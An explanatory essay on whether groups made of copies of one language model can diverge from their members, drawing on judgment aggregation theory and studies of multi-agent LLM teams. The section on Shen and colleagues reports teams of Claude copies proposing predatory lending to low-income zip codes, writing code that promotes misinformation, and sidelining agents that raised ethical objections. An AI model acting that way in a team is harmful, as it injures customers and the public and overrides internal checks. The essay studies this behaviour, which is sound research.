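# Whether a group made of copies of one AI model can hold attitudes that its members do not

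## What it means for a group to diverge from its members, and what copies of a model share

The position a court, committee or company takes does not always match what its members think. A court can find a defendant liable even though most of its judges would have ruled the other way. Philosophers and social choice theorists (who study how individual opinions combine into collective ones) have worked out when this happens, and their standard examples start from members who disagree about something. But a developer can also form a group from many copies of one language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have them work on a problem together. The copies come out of the same training and have largely the same beliefs and values, or whatever plays that part in a language model. Can such a group hold an attitude, meaning a belief, a judgment or a preference,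 that its members do not hold?

### The three judges

Much of the theory goes back to a court case that the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager devised in the 1980s. A plaintiff accuses a defendant of breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct broke it. Three judges see the matter like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
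|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the court's are not if it follows the majority on every question, because it then holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. The court could instead vote only on liability and find the defendant not liable. Or it could use a premise-based procedure, voting on each reason separately and deriving the verdict from the results. The verdict would then be "liable", which two of the three judges reject.

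This result depends on the judges disagreeing in a particular way. According to Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, the paradox arises wherever a majority supports each premise, different majorities support different premises, and only a minority of people belong to all of those majorities. Here Judges 1 and 2 form the majority on the contract question, Judges 1 and 3 form the majority on the breach question, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. If Judge 2 held Judge 1's opinions, the conflict would disappear, because a two-to-one majority would favor liability whether the court voted on the premises or on the conclusion. If all three agreed on everything, the two methods would coincide, as Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, remarks that they do for a judge sitting alone.

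List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no voting rule can meet a few modest-looking conditions all at once. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who must judge at least two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. *Universal domain* requires the rule to work for every possible combination of members' judgments, so long as each member's own judgments are rational. *Anonymity* requires it to give all members equal weight. *Systematicity* requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. The group's judgments must also be as rational as the members', which means they must be complete (the group accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts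 whatever follows from what it accepts).

The table shows why for a court of three. Exactly two judges support each of "valid contract", "breach" and "not liable". Under anonymity it makes no difference which two, and under systematicity it makes no difference which proposition, so any rule that meets both conditions, whether or not it is majority voting, must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them is inconsistent. Rejecting them is also inconsistent, because completeness would then commit the court to saying that there was no valid contract, no breach and a liable defendant.

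A similar problem arises with preferences. In a companion paper also called *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) compared their theorem with Kenneth Arrow's older theorem about rankings, which generalizes a puzzle of Condorcet's. If one voter ranks three options x, y, z, another y, z, x, and another z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Again, each voter is consistent, and the majority preferences can form a cycle only if the voters' rankings differ.

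The impossibility argument assumes universal domain, so it needs the judges' table to be a combination that the group might produce, and a group of copies may never produce it. Three copies with identical judgments give every proposition three votes or none, so majority voting returns their shared view. Some human groups may also be homogeneous enough to escape the impossibility, and List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, mentions expert panels and ideologically well-structured societies. A group can escape without full agreement if its members can be placed in a line such that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all to one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority's judgments are then those of the middle member, so they are consistent if that member's are. Theorists have since replaced List and Pettit's theorem with stronger ones, but the ones in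 List's survey keep universal domain, so the same doubt applies to them. The theorems establish that some combination of opinions causes a problem, but how often a given group produces such a combination is an empirical matter.

### Three senses of divergence

"The group thinks something its members don't" can mean at least three things. In *strict divergence*, the group holds an attitude that no member holds at that time. In *divergence from most members*, the group holds an attitude that only a minority of members hold. A *shift from the lone model* is a difference between the group's result and the result one copy gives when working alone on the same task.

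Divergence from the members and a shift from the lone model can occur separately, even in a small example. Suppose three copies of one model sit as the court, and the same model, working alone with the entire case file, finds the defendant liable. A clerk splits the file so that each copy sees only some of the evidence, the copies form the opinions in the table, and the court votes on the premises. The court's verdict is "liable", the same as the lone model's, so there is no shift. The group has still diverged from most of its members, though not strictly, because Judge 1 agrees with it. Now suppose instead that all three copies read the entire file, start out at "liable", persuade one another to change their verdict, and vote unanimously for "not liable". The group has shifted from the lone model, but no member disagrees with the group when they vote.

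Strict divergence requires a third premise. With three judges and two premises, each premise can lose only one vote and still pass, so at least one judge accepts both. But if liability also requires that the defendant had no lawful excuse, and each judge doubts a different requirement, then every requirement passes by two votes to one. Voting on the premises then yields a verdict of "liable" that no judge believes. Pettit gives a case of this form in which employees decide whether to give up a pay rise.

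Of the three, the shift from the lone model is the simplest to measure. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussion among language-model agents, compares a group's majority stance with the underlying model's answer to a direct question. A match is compatible with any amount of disagreement inside the group. A mismatch also needs careful interpretation, because a lone copy may not give the same answer twice, and counting votes can then be enough to shift the result. If the model alone answers "liable" in 60 per cent of runs, a majority of three independent copies voting without discussion will give that answer in about 65 per cent of runs, and a majority of 101 copies in about 98 per cent.

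### What an instance is

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has fixed. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next word (or piece of a word). A program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The text at any moment is the *context*, which can include instructions, documents, memory, and messages from users or other copies of the model. An *instance* is one running conversation or agent. All instances of a model have the same weights, but each has its own context.

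Philosophers disagree about what in an AI system, if anything, has a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, separate the model from the physical instance (a piece of hardware running it) and from the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in a single conversation, on whatever hardware). Here, "instance" means a virtual instance. Counting members by hardware would work poorly, since one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve many conversations at once. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes what he calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires to virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model or the machine. Counting is also a practical problem for lawyers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that creates seventeen copies of itself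 to repair a home internet connection, and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. The question of whether a group can diverge from its members makes sense only if the instances count as separate members, at least for the purpose of asking what each of them accepts.

### How instances come to differ

Chance is one source of difference. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the choice of the next word as a weighted random draw, controlled by a setting called *temperature*. The model gives each candidate word a score z, and the word's probability is proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If "yes" and "no" are the only candidates and "yes" scores one point higher, the model picks "yes" 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5. At zero, the program takes the most likely word.

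Chance alone can therefore split copies of one model the way the judges were split. Suppose three instances read the same file, and each accepts each premise with probability p, with every judgement independent of the others. The pattern in the judges' table, in any order, then occurs with probability 6p⁴(1−p)². This is about 4 per cent when p is 0.9, peaks at about 13 per cent when p is two thirds, and is zero when p is 0 or 1, because the instances then always agree.

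In practice, even temperature zero does not guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to servers processing requests in batches. Computers round their numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. That order changes with the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, reports that the company got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero. It got 1,000 identical completions when it used software that removes the effect of batch size. Completions that differ in wording may still reach the same verdict.

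The prompt matters too, including details that shouldn't. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares versions of a model that researchers trained on different mixtures of opinions. Reversing the order of the answer options mostly reversed whether a change in the mixture raised or lowered measured agreement. In *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, reversing the options moved the average score by only 0.03 on a scale from −1 to +1. The two results may be compatible, because *AuAu*'s figure is an average over many models, and shifts in opposite directions would cancel in it.

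Roles have a larger effect in the same benchmark. An authoritarian system prompt (the standing instruction an operator places before a conversation) moved most models from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them, though YandexGPT 5 hardly changed and Claude Haiku 4.5 shifted in the opposite direction. A group in which only one instance has such a prompt may therefore contain real disagreement, even though all the instances have the same weights.

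Memory has a less obvious effect. An instance that has already answered some questions has those answers in its context, and *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports that a model's earlier answers shape its later ones, so two instances that differed once by chance can go on differing. Instances can also have different information, as when the clerk splits the file, and one that has never seen the contract has little reason to believe it exists.

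So far the members have had identical weights. In many groups they are only *near-identical*, because they run on successive releases of a model or on versions with slightly different training. Beckmann and Butlin note that even a single conversation can pass between models, when a service switches between a standard model and one built for longer reasoning. Near-identical members can still disagree when they all have the same context and the temperature is zero. *Written Once, Read Differently* found that the influence of earlier answers varies between post-training releases, so two such members might respond differently to the same history. A group of this kind is somewhat closer to a human committee, and a divergence between the group and its members is weaker evidence about what exact copies can do.

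### What counts as a member's attitude

We can tell whether a group diverges from its members only if we know what the members think, and for language models this could mean three things. One is the instance's *first answer*, given before it has heard from any other instance. Another is its *response curve*, the probability of each answer in every social situation it might face. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured such a curve by telling an agent that m of the k accounts it follows had shared a post and asking, 200 times for each combination, whether it would share the post too. They then used the curves to predict how posts spread through whole networks. The third is the view the instance would settle on if it saw the whole problem.

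In the court with the divided file, Judge 2 first answers "not liable". Its response curve might show that it says "liable" nine times in ten once both colleagues do. Given the entire file, it would say "liable" straight away. The court's verdict therefore conflicts with Judge 2's first answer but agrees with its settled view, the one it would hold with the entire file. The response curve describes how the instance would answer under various conditions, so it isn't a current view on whether the defendant is liable.

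The settled view has the advantage of excluding accidents of who saw what, but it assumes that the model has one view to settle on. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that. In the study, five models made more than 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, either with no surrounding task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The task changed the answers far more than rewording or temperature did. The rate at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in one region against lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. The broad ordering of outcomes across categories remained stable, so the models were far from answering at random. Even the question with no surrounding task produced a distinct set of preferences, rather than an average of the others. "The whole problem"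 therefore has to include the task, and a difference between the group and the lone model means little unless the lone instance worked under the same instructions as the group.

There are four main views on whether copies can diverge as a group. The first is that copies that agree cannot form a group that disagrees with them, because any sensible way of combining their judgments returns the judgment they share. The second is that copies diverge as a group only to the extent that different roles, information or contexts have first made them unlike one another. The third is that interaction is enough, since identical copies that respond to each other can reach a position that none of them would have favoured alone. The fourth is that the single model was already disposed to produce the group's result, so a thorough enough test of one instance would have found it.

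## The view that copies who agree cannot form a group that disagrees with them

Suppose three copies of a model read the same case file and form the same opinion on every question in it. The group then seems unable to hold a different opinion, because any sensible way of combining three identical sets of opinions should produce that same set. This argument is a reconstruction from the theory of judgment aggregation, which theorists developed for courts, committees and electorates rather than copies of a language model.

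### The unanimity argument

Suppose every member accepts the same set of propositions, J, and that J is complete and consistent. Every vote is then unanimous, so majority voting returns exactly J.

Under the premise-based procedure, the members vote on the premises, and the group accepts their shared judgments on those premises along with whatever follows logically. If J is consistent, anything that follows is already in J. Otherwise J, being complete, would contain its negation, and that would contradict the premises. The group therefore never accepts anything that its members don't already accept. If the premises settle all the other questions, as they do in the breach-of-contract case, the group accepts the whole of J.

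Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on the verdict, and the group adopts the verdict they share. As *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) defines the procedure, the group takes no view on the premises, so it adopts only part of J but nothing that the members reject.

The view depends on unanimity preservation, the requirement that a group accept whatever all its members accept. List also describes some odd rules that violate it. An *inverse dictatorship* takes one member's judgments and adopts the negation of each. A *constant rule* gives the same result whatever the members think. Constant rules are the more realistic of the two. A review board that approves every product in effect follows one, and a group bound by its own past decisions can resemble one on questions it has already settled.

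The proof for the premise-based procedure assumes that J is consistent, which may not hold for copies. If three copies all accept that there was a contract and that the defendant broke it, but all deny liability through the same slip in reasoning, the procedure yields "liable". The group then holds a judgment that none of its members holds, even though they all agree with one another. Something similar happens if the copies accept both premises but have not drawn the conclusion. This is strict divergence, even if one describes it as the group correcting a mistake. Copies with the same weights and the same context might all make the same slip, which is unlikely in a human committee.

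### When partial agreement is enough

Copies can avoid the judges' problem without agreeing about everything. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proved that they avoid it if they can be ordered along a line so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents are on the other. List calls this condition *unidimensional alignment*.

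Suppose the group has an odd number of members. The members who accept a proposition fill the line from one end, so they include the middle member exactly when they are a majority. The majority therefore agrees with the middle member on every proposition and is as consistent as that member. Strict divergence is impossible because the middle member holds the group's entire position. With an even number of members, the group accepts only what both of the middle two accept, and it leaves a question open when the vote is tied.

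The three judges cannot be arranged in such a line. Each disagrees with the other two on one question: Judge 3 on whether there was a contract, Judge 2 on the breach and Judge 1 on liability. Each would therefore have to be at an end, and a line has only two ends. If Judge 3 also thought there was no breach, the order 1, 2, 3 would work. The court would then adopt Judge 2's opinions that there was a contract, no breach and no liability.

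In List's example, five people judge two premises, a conclusion and the rule that connects them. At least three people hold each of the majority's judgments, but only the person in the middle holds them all. So a group can agree with most of its members on every question and still have an overall position that most of them don't share.

Copies would line up in this way if they differed only in how much proof they required. Suppose the evidence for the contract is stronger than the evidence for the breach, and role prompts make one copy lenient, one moderate and one strict. The lenient copy may accept both premises, the moderate copy only the contract, and the strict copy neither. Copies that differ by chance may not line up, because chance can lead one copy to accept only the contract and another to accept only the breach.

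Alignment is sufficient for consistency but not necessary. Dietrich and List (2007) give several other sufficient conditions in *Majority voting on restricted domains*. Some order the propositions rather than the people, and some allow a different order for each subject, so that a person can be on the left on social questions and on the right on economic ones. The simplest case needs no ordering. Suppose a government has to judge whether it can afford a deficit, whether it should spend more on health care if it can, and whether it should spend more on health care. If every minister accepts the conditional claim, then everyone who thinks the deficit is affordable also supports the spending, so if a majority thinks the deficit is affordable, a majority supports the spending.

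The same reasoning applies to the court. If all the copies agree that there was a contract, each finds the defendant liable exactly when it finds a breach, so the two ways of voting give the same verdict. The verdicts can differ only if the copies disagree about both premises.

### The same verdict for different reasons

Copies can also look more alike than they are. The unanimity argument assumes agreement on everything, including the reasons, and three copies that give the same verdict may still differ in their reasons. Pettit describes three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay raise so that the company can protect them against electrocution. Each will support this only if the danger is serious, the safety measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.

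| | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Is the measure effective? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the loss bearable? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Give up the raise? | no | no | no | no |

If the members vote on the proposal itself, they keep the raise. If a chairperson instead has them vote on each of the three reasons and derives the decision from the results, the group gives up the raise, although every member opposes giving it up.

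This doesn't contradict the proof, since the employees don't have the same J. It does refute the looser claim that a group must agree with its members on any question on which they agree with one another. For this to happen, the employees must disagree fairly broadly about the premises. Each must reject at least one premise, but fewer than half can reject any particular premise, or that premise would not win a majority. This is why two premises are not enough.

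The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gives an either/or version in The Philosophers' Magazine. Ninety-nine prison guards all believe that someone is planning an escape, and that it can only be Alan, Bart or Chris. A third of them suspect Alan, a third Bart and a third Chris. Since 66 guards reject each name, a group that votes on the names will conclude that nobody is planning an escape. Lackey concludes that the group is not justified in believing that there will be an escape, even though every guard is, because their grounds conflict. If that is right, unanimity preservation is too strong a requirement for justified belief. That seems hard to accept, though, since a warden who heard that all 99 guards expected an escape would have good reason to lock the doors.

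A group can even reject a general principle that all its members accept. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, return to the three judges but treat liability as one of the premises. The court votes on the contract, the breach and liability, and derives its view of the law from the results. It finds that there was a valid contract and a breach but no liability, so it must deny that a valid contract and a breach make a defendant liable, even though this principle is the only proposition all three judges accept. This case may matter more for copies than the pay raise example, because copies could share their general principles and still differ about the facts of a case.

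### Nehring's result

*The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) shows that a stricter voting rule can prevent such conflicts in decisions like the employees'. If a proposal needs all of K premises, the group can require more than a share 1 − 1/K of the votes for each premise, which for three premises means more than two thirds. When all three premises pass, fewer than a third of the members have rejected each one, so at least one member accepts all three and supports the proposal. A group of nine would need seven votes for each premise, and Pettit's three employees would need all three votes.

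The remedy fails when the decision is slightly more complicated. Suppose the employees will pay for the safety measure if they find at least two of four warning signs: frayed cables, damp floors, old fuses and earlier shocks. All three employees have noticed the frayed cables, and each has noticed one other sign that the others missed, so each wants the measure. But by majority vote the group recognizes only the frayed cables and rejects the measure, and requiring unanimity would give the same result. Accepting a sign on a single vote would fix this case, but it would fail if each employee had noticed only one sign and no two had noticed the same one. The group would then count three signs and approve a measure that nobody wanted.

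Nehring proved that no other rule of this type avoids the problem, short of making one member a dictator. The general theorem concerns a yes-or-no decision based on yes-or-no premises, and it has the following conditions:

- Members may hold any combination of views on the premises, and each premise makes a difference to the decision in some case.
- The group settles each premise separately. It follows its members when they are unanimous about a premise, and extra support for a premise never causes the group to reject it.
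- Accepting a further premise never turns a "yes" decision into a "no".
- No single premise is either necessary or sufficient for a "yes".

If there are at least five premises, every rule except dictatorship then overturns a unanimous verdict for some combination of opinions. With fewer than five, the only exceptions are decisions in which every minimal set of premises that guarantees a "yes", and every minimal set of rejections that guarantees a "no", has exactly two members. "At least two out of three" is one of these, and majority voting never overturns a unanimous verdict on it. "At least two out of four" isn't, because it takes three rejections to guarantee a "no".

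The pay decision falls outside the theorem because each of its premises is necessary. For decisions with some necessary or sufficient premises, Nehring removes those premises one at a time. If no premises remain, a large enough group can use a rule that treats everyone equally and gives nobody a veto. If what remains is a decision outside the theorem, equal treatment is still possible, but a single member can block or force the group's judgment on some premise. Otherwise, one member must have sole control over at least one premise.

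Like List and Pettit's theorem, this one does not apply to copies that never produce the combination of opinions that causes the problem. Nehring also doubts that overturning a unanimous verdict is always wrong. Overturning one is hard to defend when people are deciding in their own interest, as the employees are, and easier to defend when they share responsibility for a decision, as judges do.

### Evidence that the group must ignore

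Unlike the employees and the guards, the jurors in another of Lackey's examples do not disagree about anything. They are hearing a murder trial, and all of them know of reliable hearsay that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has ruled it inadmissible. The rest of the evidence supports his innocence. Each juror believes that he is guilty, but the jury may consider only the admissible evidence, so it concludes that he is innocent. Some philosophers think the jury justifiedly believes that he is innocent, although no juror justifiedly believes it.

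The unanimity argument does not rule this out, because the jury's verdict comes from the jurors' judgment of what the admissible evidence supports, not from their beliefs about whether the defendant did it. The jurors all make the same judgment about the evidence, and the jury agrees with them on that. The jury disagrees with its members only if its verdict is also a belief about what the defendant did.

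Lackey holds that a group believes something only if at least some of the relevant members believe it. If none do, the group can only *accept* the claim, or take it as its public position. Individuals can do this too. In an interview with Marshall, in *on testimony*, Lackey pointed out that a judge can accept professionally that a defendant is innocent while believing that she is guilty. On this view the jury has a verdict but no matching belief. Lackey also rejects the claim about justification. Simion (2022), in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups'*, reports Lackey's argument that the law may justify the jury's conclusion but the evidence does not, because the hearsay still counts against innocence when a court refuses to hear it.

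One reason for tying a group's beliefs to its members' is that groups could otherwise choose their beliefs. Lackey imagines a tobacco company where everyone knows the evidence on smoking and lung cancer but agrees not to treat it as the company's evidence. If their agreement settled what the company believed, the company could believe that smoking was safe, and it wouldn't be lying when it told its customers so. Lackey uses the same argument against the idea that premise-based voting determines what a group believes, since members could switch voting rules until they got the belief they wanted. A reviewer of Lackey's *The Epistemology of Groups* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that members may not be free to do this, for example because the group's charter fixes the rule. The reply seems to work for the jury too, because the judge, not the jurors, excluded the hearsay. So the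 danger of manipulation is not enough to show that the jury lacks a belief, and Lackey has to rely on the comparison with the single judge.

Simion defends the jury's belief differently, by distinguishing "the jurors", who are just some people, from "the jury", which exists only because certain rules govern those people. A jury's main task is to evaluate evidence, so some of these rules concern what it ought to believe, and Simion takes the ban on hearsay to be one of them. The jury is then justified in believing that the defendant is innocent, although the jurors are not. But the hearsay in this example is reliable, and it is odd to try to find out what happened by ignoring reliable evidence. A ban might still improve verdicts over many trials, but that would be a reason to follow the rule, and not obviously a reason to think this defendant innocent.

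Other philosophers have looked for cases that do not depend on legal rules. In *Pragmatic encroachment and justified group belief*, Biebel (2023) discusses one of Silva's cases, in which a group reaches a justified conclusion from complicated charts. Each member later forgets the details and suspends judgment without telling the others, and the group carries on as before. Biebel finds this hard to imagine, because people who forget the evidence for something usually remain confident that it was good. The case is easier to imagine with copies of a language model, since an instance whose context no longer includes the charts or the conclusion may have nothing left to be confident about. The group's conclusion would then survive only in its records, and it is debatable whether a record is a belief.

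Biebel's own argument starts from the idea that a belief needs more evidence when a mistake would have worse consequences. A stranger's word that the next train is the express may be enough for someone going to lunch, but not for someone who will lose a work permit by arriving late. If a group has more to lose than its members do, the same evidence could justify the members' belief but not the group's. The argument depends on a disputed theory of justification. It also concerns whether a belief is justified, so it does not show that a group can believe what its members don't.

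Either exception could apply to copies. The jury's situation is easier to create because it works even if the copies are exactly alike. A developer could show three copies the entire file and tell them to ignore the hearsay. All three might then return a verdict of "innocent" but, when asked separately what really happened, say that the defendant did it. A single copy with the same file and instruction could do the same, as Lackey's judge can, so the gap would not depend on there being a group. In the pay decision, by contrast, no copy working alone from its own judgments would give up the raise. That case requires copies that differ on at least three premises, and how often chance alone would produce that pattern depends on how much copies vary when they read the same file.

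## The view that divergence comes from roles, divided information and context

Developers usually give the copies in a group different roles or information. For example, they make one copy the manager and another the programmer, show them different documents, and let each build up its own history of messages. On one view, a group of copies departs from its members, or from what one copy would do alone, only because someone has given the copies different jobs, evidence or instructions.

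The argument for this view is that copies share their weights, so any systematic difference between them must come from their contexts. Chance can also make their answers differ, but it seems to add only noise around an answer they share.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an organization of AI agents by three things: the model behind each agent, the message links between agents, and each agent's role prompt. If every agent runs on the same model, only the links and the role prompts can explain why the organization behaves differently from a single copy. People who hold the view discussed here would attribute the difference to the role prompts and the different contexts they lead to, while people who think interaction is enough to cause it would attribute it to the links.

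### Consultancies and software teams made of Claude

Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, built two kinds of team out of copies of one model and gave the same tasks to the teams and to a single copy. Their main experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

The first team was a consultancy that wrote proposals for clients. It had managers (such as a research director), specialists (such as a cost analyst) and interns who searched the web. The agents emailed the colleagues on their contact lists, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The ten client requests were based on cases in which US federal agencies had penalized companies. One request asked how a bank could make more profit from consumer loans. The lender Countrywide had once done this by charging minority borrowers more.

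The other team wrote software. A project manager split each job into tickets and assigned them to programmers, who needed a colleague's approval for their work. The team had two jobs, bringing the total number of tasks to twelve. One was a program that recommends 50 news articles to get as many views as possible, using data in which false articles tend to attract more views. The other was a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

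For the software jobs, the lone copy could work for more rounds. For the consultancy tasks, it received a list of the team's roles and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them before writing its proposal. If thinking in terms of roles were enough to change the proposals, the lone copy's proposals should have changed too.

Seven language models from different companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics rubric came from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. For the software, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted either views and false articles or costs and missed cases of sepsis.

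On average, the teams did better than the lone copy on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consultancy tasks, the lone copy's ethics score was 2.92 points higher than the team's. Some of this gap came from refusals, because the lone copy refused more often and a refusal earns a very high ethics score. But the gap was still 2.27 points when the researchers removed all refusals, so the lone copy's proposals were also less harmful when it accepted the job.

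Human raters found the same difference. Shen and colleagues asked online workers to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The workers had to judge what would happen if a company followed the proposal, so that cautious wording would not raise a proposal's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the teams' proposals averaged 0.38 and the lone copy's averaged 0.72. Only one person rated each proposal, and none of the raters was recruited as an expert in ethics, but the result makes it unlikely that the gap comes only from how the AI graders score proposals.

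For example, in one run of the bank's request, the lone copy refused to help the bank target vulnerable people and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. A team proposed looking for customers in zip codes with household incomes below $45,000, selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles, and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

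This is a shift from the lone model. It is harder to say whether the teams also diverged from their own members, because the researchers graded the finished work and not the agents' opinions.

### Narrow jobs and ignored objections

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to find out why the teams behaved differently, and they offer two main explanations.

One source of divergence is the division of the task. When a manager splits up a job, each agent thinks about its own part and tends to overlook any constraint that the manager didn't include in it. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, did their work without considering them. The copy that worked alone had the whole problem in its context and always reasoned about ethics explicitly.

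In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the program should minimize the spread of misinformation. A different agent wrote the code that ranks the articles. The code gives each article a priority equal to 0.7 times its misinformation score plus 0.3 times the program's confidence, and puts the articles with the highest priority first. As a result, 88 per cent of the recommended articles were false, compared with 20 per cent when a single copy wrote the program alone.

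The formula would make sense in a tool that picks out suspicious articles for a human to check, so the programmer may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. If so, the team built a program that promotes misinformation, although none of its members wanted one. That would resemble strict divergence only if a program's behavior can count as the team's attitude.

The other explanation is that objections got lost. Agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then stopped writing to the senders. The work continued among the agents willing to do it. Some agents also added warnings to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. In the software team, the problem was more often deference. One programmer devised a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague approved it, although it had written a more balanced algorithm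 itself.

Excluding objectors could shift a group even if no member had a special role, which is a problem for the view that roles and information fully explain the divergence. Suppose that a copy working alone refuses a request in 40 per cent of runs. Five copies with identical prompts receive the request, each decides independently, and those that accept carry on without the others. The group then fails to deliver only if all five refuse, which happens in about 1 per cent of runs. The copies disagree only by chance, but working around objectors consistently makes the group more likely to go ahead. In the actual consultancy, objections did depend partly on roles, so the example shows only that this kind of shift does not require different roles.

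### Different structures and different models

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, mixes of specialists and generalists, and email connections. The gap did not depend strongly on any of these, although one might expect it to vary with the agents' jobs if different jobs explain it. Instructions mattered more, with higher ethics scores when fewer of the agents had prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics. But all 90 versions divided the work among agents with different roles, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without any division.

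The choice of model made a large difference. The researchers repeated the experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, a later release, and compared how far the teams fell below the lone copy on ethics, this time on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Setting | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

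The gap nearly closed in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, the ethics scores of the lone copy and the team both rose by about 0.21 with Opus 4.5, so the gap did not change.

Both models' teams had the same kinds of jobs and ways of communicating, so those arrangements alone can't explain why one model's teams behaved much worse than its lone copies and the other's mostly didn't. The arrangements may be necessary for the gap, but whether it appears also depends on how the model responds to them.

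The results for OpenAI's models support the same conclusion. GPT-4.1 got low ethics scores both alone and in teams, so the two scores could not differ much. GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send emails in the right format and did worse than the lone copy on the business goals. The researchers also graded the GPT proposals against OpenAI's published rules for its models, and found differences between teams and lone copies in only some scenarios. For example, the lone copy scored 1.4 points higher on the bank's request, but only 0.3 points higher on a request about a company's valuation.

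### What the comparison cannot separate

A team differs from a lone copy in several ways, any of which could contribute to the gap. Its members have different roles, work on different parts of the task and see different messages. They can also persuade, ignore or exclude one another, and together they may write far more text than one copy would.

Further comparisons could separate these possible causes. One group could have email but no role prompts, with every member seeing the whole request. Another could have different roles but no way to leave anyone out. A single copy could also do all the sub-tasks one after another, starting each with an empty context. If its proposals were as harmful as the team's, narrow contexts would be enough to explain the gap, without any effect from the agents' conversation.

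*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides some controlled evidence about narrow tasks. The study used teams whose members each held some of the facts needed for a decision. In some teams, a coordinator chose each speaker and asked them a question, while in others the members took turns. On a set of finance problems, the coordinated teams did worse, and their disadvantage grew by about 15 percentage points when one member held nearly all the facts. The coordinator's questions were often too specific, so that member reported only part of what it knew. When the researchers replaced the questions with "It is your turn to contribute" and regenerated the messages, this extra disadvantage disappeared.

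In both TeamGym and the consultancy, an agent did what a colleague asked and left out something important that the request didn't mention. But the TeamGym agents left out facts, and that doesn't show that ethical concerns get left out in the same way.

TeamGym also shows that leaving members out can help. In a set of tax problems, some members had source documents but none of the facts that mattered. Deleting their messages before the final decision raised the success rate from 21 to 69 per cent. The effect of exclusion therefore depends on which members the group excludes.

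### Copies that each hold part of the evidence

*Hidden-profile* tasks come closer to isolating the effect of divided information. Psychologists developed them in the 1980s to study how human groups pool what they know. All the members see shared facts that favor the wrong option. Each member also has a fact that the others lack, and the right option becomes clear only when the members combine these facts. No member knows in advance that the others have different information.

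Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested language models on 65 such tasks. In one of them, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate their village. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill. All four know that West City and East Town are ready to receive them, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. The private facts are:

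- Leader 1: the river is just below the bridge.
- Leader 2: a dam upstream is about to release water.
- Leader 3: a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- Leader 4: a huge fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two together rule out the tunnel. No leader alone can work out that this leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by car.

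The four copies have the same job here and would probably agree if they had the same facts. If they fail to pool what they know, the group's choice agrees with their first answers but conflicts with the views they would settle on with all the facts. If they succeed, the group reaches an answer that none of them started with. They may all accept that answer by the end, so this case is a change of mind rather than strict divergence.

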